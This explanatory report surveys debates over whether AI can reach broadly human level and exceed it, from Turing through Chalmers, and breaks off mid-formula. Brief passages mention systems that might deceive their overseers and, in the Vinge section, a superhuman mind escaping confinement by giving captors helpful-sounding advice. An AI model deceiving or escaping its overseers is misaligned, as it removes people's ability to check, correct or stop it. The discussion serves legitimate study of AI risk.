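# Whether AI can reach broadly human level, and whether human level would be its ceiling

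## What "human level" and "upper bound" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer programs to do things people use their minds for, such as reading, planning, writing software or proving theorems. Since about 1950, its researchers and critics have argued over whether machines can match people across cognitive work as a whole, not only at single tasks such as chess, and whether human ability sets a limit. Machines may be unable to pass that limit, or may gain little by passing it. Alternatively, systems well beyond it may be possible and would change the danger that AI poses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, observes that many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level systems as a target for the next decade. People who seem to disagree about these two questions are often answering different ones, because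 "human level", "possible" and "limit" each have several meanings.

### The vocabulary

Broadly human-level AI is a system about as good as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, though better or worse at particular ones. This report uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean the same thing, but many people use it for something stronger. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

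Transformative AI is defined by its impact on the economy and society, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Holden Karnofsky in 2016 and note that forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A collection of specialised programs might transform the economy without any of them reaching human level, and an AGI that its developer kept in-house might not have a transformative effect for a while.

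The best-known attempt to bring order to all this is Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, also from DeepMind. They separate performance (how well a system does a task, compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks over which it does that well). A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate and yet general. The resulting scheme looks like this, with examples as they stood in September 2023:

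| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
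| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none; this would be superintelligence |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but did mathematics at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They think Competent fits most earlier uses of "AGI", and they put OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

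The scheme has gaps, some of which its inventors acknowledge. They do not list the tasks that make up "most" or set the percentage a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the choice between narrow and general with five grades of breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, adds the practical objection that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

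The percentiles in the table refer to adults who already have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the median human level and equate it with "Competent", but the two standards differ. The median person cannot audit a company or read an X-ray, whereas a "Competent" system must match the median auditor or radiologist at those tasks. A machine that matched the median person at each task separately would be unqualified for nearly every profession that requires training.

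### Uneven systems and shifting comparisons

Real systems climb such a ladder unevenly. The same system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others, a profile many authors call "jagged". The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), this is a problem for users because the tasks a system does well can look like the ones it does badly.

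Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) quantify the pattern in *A Definition of AGI*. They split human cognition into ten domains, following a standard theory from intelligence testing. Measured against a well-educated adult, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. They warn that a system can use its strengths to compensate for its weaknesses, which makes it look more general than it is.

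Because AI skills are uneven, a machine exactly at human level in everything will probably never exist. By the time its weaker skills reach the typical person's, its stronger ones will have passed the best person's. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. The order in which skills arrive also affects safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it acquires sound ethical reasoning.

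Even on a fixed set of tasks, whether an AI counts as human level depends on which people it is compared with. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does nothing he could not do on his own, although it works faster and lacks a creative spark. Most people could not do Goertzel's research, so if he is right, Astra is well above the median person at that kind of work and about level with Goertzel himself.

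Goertzel's remark suggests that the system falls far short of a large organisation, since a faster Goertzel is still one person, unless many copies of the system can work together. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's own five-step scale includes AI that does the "work of an organization", a comparison missing from DeepMind's 2023 levels. Genewein and colleagues have since used a large organisation as the standard for superintelligence. To qualify, a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. The date stops the experts from winning by building a superintelligence first. On the same evidence, then, the same system can count as superhuman, roughly human or far below the standard, depending on what it is compared with. The evidence here is thin, since it is one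 user's impression of his own work.

### Three senses of "possible"

Someone who says that human-level AI is impossible may mean that physics or mathematics rules it out. Intelligence does have mathematical limits. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, so no machine can solve every problem. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that does best on average across all computable tasks. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines can only approximate it from below. But limits of this kind lie far above anything people do, and nobody has shown that people escape them, so they are little evidence about whether a machine could match a person.

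A more modest claim is that present methods will not reach human level. Those methods consist mostly of training large networks on text, training them further with feedback, and then giving them more computing time to reason. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether these methods are enough for AGI. Someone can doubt them and still think AI can reach human level. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, recommend that the field build models of how the world works, and aim above human level from the start.

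A system may also be possible to build but too expensive for anyone to build or use. The relevant quantity is compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, and *effective compute* adjusts for that. Genewein and colleagues assume that costs fall fourfold each year, which they consider conservative. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The trend may not last that long.

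A cheap capability may still go unused. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when organisations start using it, and when it shows up in productivity or jobs. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity arrived two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

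### Three readings of "upper bound"

Human level would be a ceiling on what anyone can build only if something made progress stop there. Goertzel calls it "an arbitrary point", and machines have already passed it on single tasks. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because engineers can copy a program, speed it up and give it more memory, none of which they can do to a brain. They consider recursive self-improvement as one way past human level, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. They leave open where the real ceiling is.

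A limit on how useful ability can be is separate from a limit on ability itself. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already plays perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the strongest human chess player in history, yet Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. It therefore matters whether persuasion, military planning or running a company is more like noughts and crosses or more like chess. Even if superintelligent machines can be built, they might gain little in areas where people already do nearly as well as the situation allows.

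For safety, human level would be an upper bound if systems at that level already posed all the dangers that safety work has to consider. Morris and colleagues instead expect the main risks to change as AI becomes more capable. Below the Expert level, they expect harm to come mainly from people misusing AI; at Expert, from the displacement of workers; and at Exceptional and above, from systems that might deceive the people in charge of them. The last risk concerns *oversight*, people's ability to check, correct and if necessary stop what an AI system does. Sarma and colleagues add that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may arrive before AGI, however it is defined.

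These readings are independent. A person can believe both that machines will far surpass us and that the danger starts well below human level. For that person, the prospect of superintelligence adds little to the case for starting safety work now.

### Why remote work became the test

The working choice of tasks for testing whether a system is at human level has become remote work, meaning jobs that need only a computer and an internet connection. *Remote-work substitution* means that AI does the whole of such a job, at a quality an employer would accept. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested an earlier version of this idea. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he proposed in 2005 that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid to do.

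Remote work is a practical standard because it requires no body, so slow progress in robotics doesn't affect the result. It also produces something, such as a report or a piece of software, that an assessor can compare with a professional's work. Wages provide a rough way to weigh tasks against each other, since they reflect what people will pay for each kind of work. Two measures are based on remote work. The *automation rate* is the share of test projects on which judges find an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%.

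This measure leaves out all physical work and most of what people do for each other without pay. Morris and colleagues doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence, since abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price. They would also test whether a system can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help, which a single finished project may not reveal. The measure also misses some abilities that matter for safety, such as deceiving a supervisor, because few employers hire for them. And law or custom might keep a system out of a job even if it passes every test of quality, which is why Morris and colleagues would judge what a system can do rather than whether anyone has deployed it.

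### Is "human level" a definite property at all?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it is not. People differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and no standard list of tasks exists on which to compare them with a machine. He calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison, unfit to serve as a definition. In his formalism the generality of an agent *A* is an average score,

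$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)],$$

where μ says how often each task τ comes up, Π is the score on that task, and *B* is the budget of time, memory and compute. Leave out μ or *B* and the claim that *A* is generally intelligent is neither true nor false; it is incomplete.

Whether a system outscores a person on average can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on short tasks and 0.2 on tasks that run for weeks, while a typical person scores 0.7 on both. If nine in ten tasks are short, the system averages 0.875 and beats the person. If half are short, the same system averages 0.575 and loses.

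Goldfeder and colleagues make a different objection, that people are not general in the first place. They argue that evolution fitted us to a narrow range of tasks, and that we don't notice the others because we can't do them. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. The disagreement is largely about what "general" means, and if Goldfeder and colleagues are right, there is *more* room above human level.

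The reply to Majumdar is that a rough threshold is enough. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence don't need sharp borders as long as they are far apart. Their formal support is weaker than it looks, because the measure they borrow from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight, is itself one particular choice of μ. But the reply doesn't depend on that measure. If a system beats large teams of experts at virtually everything, hardly any mixture of tasks would rank the experts higher. Remote work also supplies much of what Majumdar says is missing: a family of tasks, wages to weight them, an employer's standard to score them, and a human's pay as the budget.

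His objection still applies near the threshold. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Anyone predicting the year AI will reach human level has to settle that first. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", although the two sound like much the same thing.

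## The first arguments for and against thinking machines, 1950 to 1993

### Turing's case

Definitions were already a problem in 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would guess wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. The players only type, so looks, voice and strength don't count. Remote work appeals as a test today partly for the same reason.

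Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have no better than a 70% chance of telling it from a human. This is a modest standard, because a program could meet it by making convincing small talk and still be useless in most jobs. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", which is much closer to broadly human-level AI.

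Turing argued that a digital computer was the right kind of machine to consider because it is universal. Many machines jump between definite states, as a light switch does, and a table can list which state follows which. Given the table, a single digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any such machine. So instead of searching through everything engineers might invent, we can ask whether some program would make one ordinary computer play the game well.

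Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he spent much of the paper on nine objections. He thought that people who say a machine will never be kind, fall in love or do anything new were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which had tiny memories. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he rarely worked out all the consequences of his own instructions. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it, which is also true of the developers of today's large networks.

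His list also included objections from mathematical logic, consciousness and the lack of rules for human behaviour. Lucas, Searle and Dreyfus made fuller versions of these objections in later decades.

Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits.

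### The argument from physics

Universality, as Turing used it, covers machines with definite states, and he granted that the nervous system is not one of them. Nerve impulses vary continuously, and a small error about the size of one can make a large difference to the next. The case that a computer could do a brain's work anyway runs like this:

1. A brain is a finite physical system that obeys the laws of physics.
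2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, as closely as anyone needs.
3. So a computer with the right program could respond to questions and instructions as a brain would.
4. Cognitive work consists of such responses, so a computer could do any cognitive work that a person can.

The best-known defence of the second step is the physicist David Deutsch's *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). Alonzo Church and Turing had conjectured in 1936 that Turing's idealised machine can compute everything we would naturally call computable. Deutsch turned this into a claim about nature, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system of finite size. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment could statistically distinguish the computer's outputs from the system's.

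Taken that strictly, the principle fails for Turing's machine in classical physics, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states but there are only countably many ways to prepare a finite input for the machine. Deutsch argued that a quantum computer does satisfy the principle, given what physicists know about the forces of nature. That computer can calculate exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine.

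The argument about brains requires much less than a perfect simulation. Turing's example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answer for π, but if it chose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, an interrogator would have great trouble telling the two machines apart. Similarly, a simulated accountant has to get the accounts right about as often as a particular human accountant would, but it doesn't have to give the same answer as that person on a given day.

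None of this is a proof. Deutsch compared his principle with the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute the principle, since nobody can try every possible program, but physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He saw no paradox in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can. The objection to the first step that worried Turing was telepathy. He thought the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, and he saw that if telepathy was real, human bodies might not follow the known laws of physics. That evidence has not held up, and the first step is now the least controversial of the four.

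The argument doesn't establish how much computing power a simulated brain would need. Deutsch's computer has unlimited memory and time, and simulating a brain molecule by molecule might be far beyond any practical computer. Nobody knew how much power even a cruder simulation would need. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

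The argument that a suitable program exists also leaves open how to find it. Turing guessed that playing his game would take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and educate it, partly by reward and punishment. By the late 1990s an ordinary desktop computer had more storage than he had estimated, but no program met his forecast because nobody knew how to write one.

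### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed that a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 refutes the idea that a mind is a machine. Every machine, he argued, is a concrete instance of a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel had shown that for any consistent system *S* able to do simple arithmetic, there is a formula *G* that in effect states "*S* cannot prove this formula". If *S* proved *G*, it would prove something false. So a consistent *S* cannot prove *G*, which makes *G* true. Lucas concluded that we can see the truth of a formula the machine cannot prove, so no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

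The weak point is the word "consistent". What the reasoning establishes is a conditional, and the machine can prove that as well:

$$S \vdash \mathrm{Con}(S) \rightarrow G$$

Here Con(*S*) is the statement that *S* is consistent. To get from the conditional to *G* itself, a person has to know that *S* is consistent, which *S* cannot prove about itself. People may well know this about a simple system, but nobody has shown that they could know it about a system as complicated as a human mathematician's mind. Hilary Putnam had made this reply to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, and Turing had made much the same point in 1950. Turing added that people often answer wrongly themselves, and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once.

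The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the Gödel argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He reasoned that if mathematical insight is not computable, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for that process in quantum gravity. This contradicts the second step above, though Deutsch had called such physics logically possible. But no well-tested theory contains such a process, and the main reason to think that brains use one is the Gödel argument, which doesn't work.

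Lucas and Penrose deny that computers could match everything people do, so their objection is about performance. Lucas's argument concerns a very narrow task, certifying the Gödel formula of a rival's mind. No accountant or programmer has to do that, and a machine that failed at it could still do every remote job. Penrose's argument goes further, since it implies that computers should fall behind people wherever mathematics takes insight, and people can test that. Neither man ruled out all artificial minds. Lucas allowed that people might one day make something of silicon with a mind of its own, and if Penrose were right, engineers could try to build devices that use the same physics as the brain.

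### Skill without rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on everyday skill instead of logic. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver changes gear by the feel of the car, and a chess master sees a good move before calculating. Dreyfus thought this know-how comes from having a body, from practice and from caring how things turn out. He also thought nobody could write it down completely as facts and rules, because every rule needs further rules about when to apply it. The AI programs of his day consisted of facts and rules, so he concluded that they would not reach human skill, however many rules their programmers added.

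Turing had already accepted that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every situation. His example was a driver who knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one, and has no rule for when a fault turns on both. But he distinguished such rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works whether or not its owner knows them. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by laws of behaviour. He also argued that failing to find such laws would be little evidence against them. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next.

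A machine can therefore learn a skill that no one has written down. The units of a neural network follow simple laws, and the skill is stored in the strengths of their connections. Dreyfus later agreed that his objection to rules did not apply to neural networks, but he doubted that, without bodies and needs like ours, they would generalise as people do. Critics of learning systems have since developed that doubt in several ways.

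Dreyfus described know-how that, unlike a Gödel formula, nearly every job requires. He denied that the machines of his time could do such work, and he was right, since programs made of handwritten rules never came near human breadth. But he argued against only one way of building machines, and his argument sets no limit on what a machine built another way could do.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle based his argument on two claims, that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something, and that running a computer program is never sufficient by itself. To support the second claim, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in questions, and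 he follows the rules to pass out answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer also has only the program and the symbols, so he inferred that it doesn't understand either. He applied this argument to any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine.

The most popular reply to Searle is that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle acts only as the processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese although he does not. This sounds odd, but it is enough to block Searle's inference, because one part's failure to understand does not show that the whole system fails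 to understand.

Other critics proposed putting the room inside a robot, with a camera supplying some of the symbols and other symbols controlling motors. Searle replied, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, that he would still only be following rules about symbols. He added that the proposal gives up the claim he was attacking, because it makes understanding depend on causal links with the world as well as on a program.

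In another reply, which draws on the argument from physics, the program copies a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle held that even this program would lack understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The comparison may hold for consciousness, but it fails for most office work, because a simulated addition gives a real sum and an employer could file a tax return that a simulated accountant produced.

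Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He didn't deny that machines could do the work, and he stipulated that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* uses "strong AI" differently, to mean the possibility of a machine with the same cognitive *abilities* as people. Lucas attacked that possibility, but Searle's argument doesn't address it.

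Turing had answered an earlier version of this objection. In a 1949 lecture, Geoffrey Jefferson had said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners use oral questions to tell whether a student has understood something or learnt it parrot-fashion. If a machine could defend its sonnet line by line under such questioning, a critic who still denied that it thought would struggle to explain how he knew that other people think. Turing did not claim to have explained consciousness, but he thought his question about machines could be answered without doing so.

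### Human level as a stage

In all these disputes, the goal was to match people. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, asked what would come next. Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He noted that the human form had taken only a million years of evolution. At many times the lizard's cost, engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They could educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. The argument depends on these cost estimates. If going from an ordinary mind to Newton's adds little to the cost of the earlier steps, a project that reaches human level will soon pass it. But Good was guessing at the costs, and how long evolution took is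 an uncertain guide to what engineers will find hard.

The better-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

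The conclusion depends on two assumptions that Good didn't defend. He started with a machine that is by definition far above us, so his argument covers only what happens after that point, and a machine that only equals an average engineer adds just one engineer. He also assumed that better designers keep finding better designs, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Researchers now study this question with models of recursive self-improvement. Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century was wrong. He was closer on how it would be built, expecting the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

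Vinge took up the argument in 1993. He observed that most of the controversy was about whether people could create human equivalence in a machine. If they could, he had little doubt that they could build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. He called the result the Singularity, a point beyond which our models of the future stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's proviso about docility and thought Good had not faced its consequences. In his view, a machine more intelligent than people would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

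Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never come if Penrose or Searle was right. That follows from Penrose's argument but not from Searle's, because a machine that designs better machines without understanding anything would set off the same chain of improvements.

Vinge also distinguished two ways of being more than human. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, and he thought even this would be enough to defeat confinement. Someone locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would have years of their own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that set them free. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind different in kind from ours. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever produce a human insight, and suggested that such a superhuman mind might be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's.

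The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a person with paper, a rulebook and enough time can carry out any computation, even one they don't understand, and a dog cannot. Turing used such a person to explain what a digital computer is. In principle, then, people could work through every step of a strongly superhuman mind by hand. Like Searle in his room, they would not understand the answers they passed out, and a single answer might take longer than a lifetime.

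## The case that human ability is not a natural stopping point, 2000 to 2020

Good and Vinge both assumed that whoever built a machine as intelligent as a person would soon build a better one. Between 2000 and 2020, philosophers and computer scientists spelled out the steps behind that assumption, which made it easier to see where those steps might fail.

### What evolution shows

People often started by arguing that engineers should be able to produce something as good as the human brain, because natural selection produced it without foresight and engineers have foresight. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed, long before people built aeroplanes, that things heavier than air can fly.

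Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. In the general version, the blind process of evolution produced human intelligence, so creating it can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably find their own way to do it. In the other, engineers copy evolution by breeding programs on a fast computer, keeping the most intelligent and repeating until they have applied as much selection as our ancestors went through.

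Copying evolution would take a vast amount of computation. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and all other animals together raise the total tenfold, the world contains about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic electrical one. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of nervous systems in one year. (The inputs they list give a minimum nearer 10³⁴, which strengthens the conclusion.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could need far less computation than evolution did, since much natural selection went into traits such as immune defenses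 against parasites. But nobody knew whether this would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

Developers have since made their progress by the general route. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which even the slowest of those imaginary computers would finish in two millionths of a second. However, GPT-4 learned from text that people had written, so its developers started with products of human intelligence that evolution did not have.

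Both versions also infer that evolution was likely to produce intelligence, because it did so here. Shulman and Bostrom mainly question this step. Intelligent life might arise on most planets that have life, or it might take extraordinary luck and arise on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence arose, so our own existence may tell us nothing about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

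Whether it tells us anything depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from the fact that one exists. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find that your room number is ten or lower. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. A low number was certain after heads and had a 1% chance after tails, so the odds are 100 to 1 for heads. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence already favours the hypothesis with more people. Tails then starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour, and the low number cancels them, making heads and tails equally likely.

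The second assumption supports the evolution argument almost too strongly. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so the assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ before we consider any biological evidence. Even evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would then make no practical difference. Anyone who finds this absurd has to use the first assumption and look for evidence that the selection effect can't have distorted.

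We would find intelligence in our own line however unlikely it was to evolve, so other animals are better evidence of how easily it evolves. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and so did crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours later. Evolving these abilities therefore probably did not require rare luck. Shulman's slides on his analysis with Bostrom, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person may be very hard, or the luck may have come earlier, if the worm's nervous system happened to be easy to extend.

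The objection therefore weakens the claim that human-level AI is easy to build. Human-level intelligence is still physically possible, because it evolved on Earth, even if that took luck.

Evolution also gives a reason to doubt that human intelligence is the highest possible. An article in the magazine Skeptic points out that a human head had to fit through the birth canal and a human brain had to economise on calories. Our brains may have stopped growing because of these constraints, even if larger ones would have been better, and neither constraint applies to a computer. But brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, but it is not three times as intelligent.

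### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a numbered argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
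2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument makes an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, which are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. The argument is therefore about what people and machines will be capable of, and a successful worldwide ban would not refute it. In 2010 he thought AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

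Chalmers supports the first premise with an argument from evolution and a version of the argument from physics, in which engineers simulate a brain closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. He avoids Searle's objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

The second premise matters most here because it takes the argument past human level. Chalmers defends it with the idea of an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and Chalmers expects the same of learning algorithms and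 artificial evolution. If emulation came first, emulated researchers could run on faster hardware and help find an extendible method.

Anyone who rejects this premise has to hold that humans are at some kind of limit. Perhaps nothing more intelligent is possible, or no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones, or we can build minds as intelligent as our own but no more so. Chalmers found none of these very plausible, but he didn't claim to have refuted them. The last possibility has a more specific form now than it had in 2010. A system that learns only by imitating human writing might level off near the best human work, in which case the method would not be extendible beyond human level. Developers can partly avoid this by also training on results, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

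The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI++ needs 100 times human intelligence. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation reaches that level. Chalmers also raises the case in which a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above where it started, however many generations follow. We can't tell from the argument which case is closer to the truth. The machines pass human level in both, so a person can reject the intelligence explosion and still accept that human ability is no ceiling.

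Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It requires some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and that tends to increase along with other abilities we care about. He found this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The process could therefore produce a system with very uneven abilities.

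### A scale that continues past people

To claim that something is above human level, one needs a scale that continues beyond it. IQ tests don't provide one, because they rank people against other people. The measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 makes no reference to people:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{e\in E}2^{-K(e)}\,V_{e}^{\pi}$$

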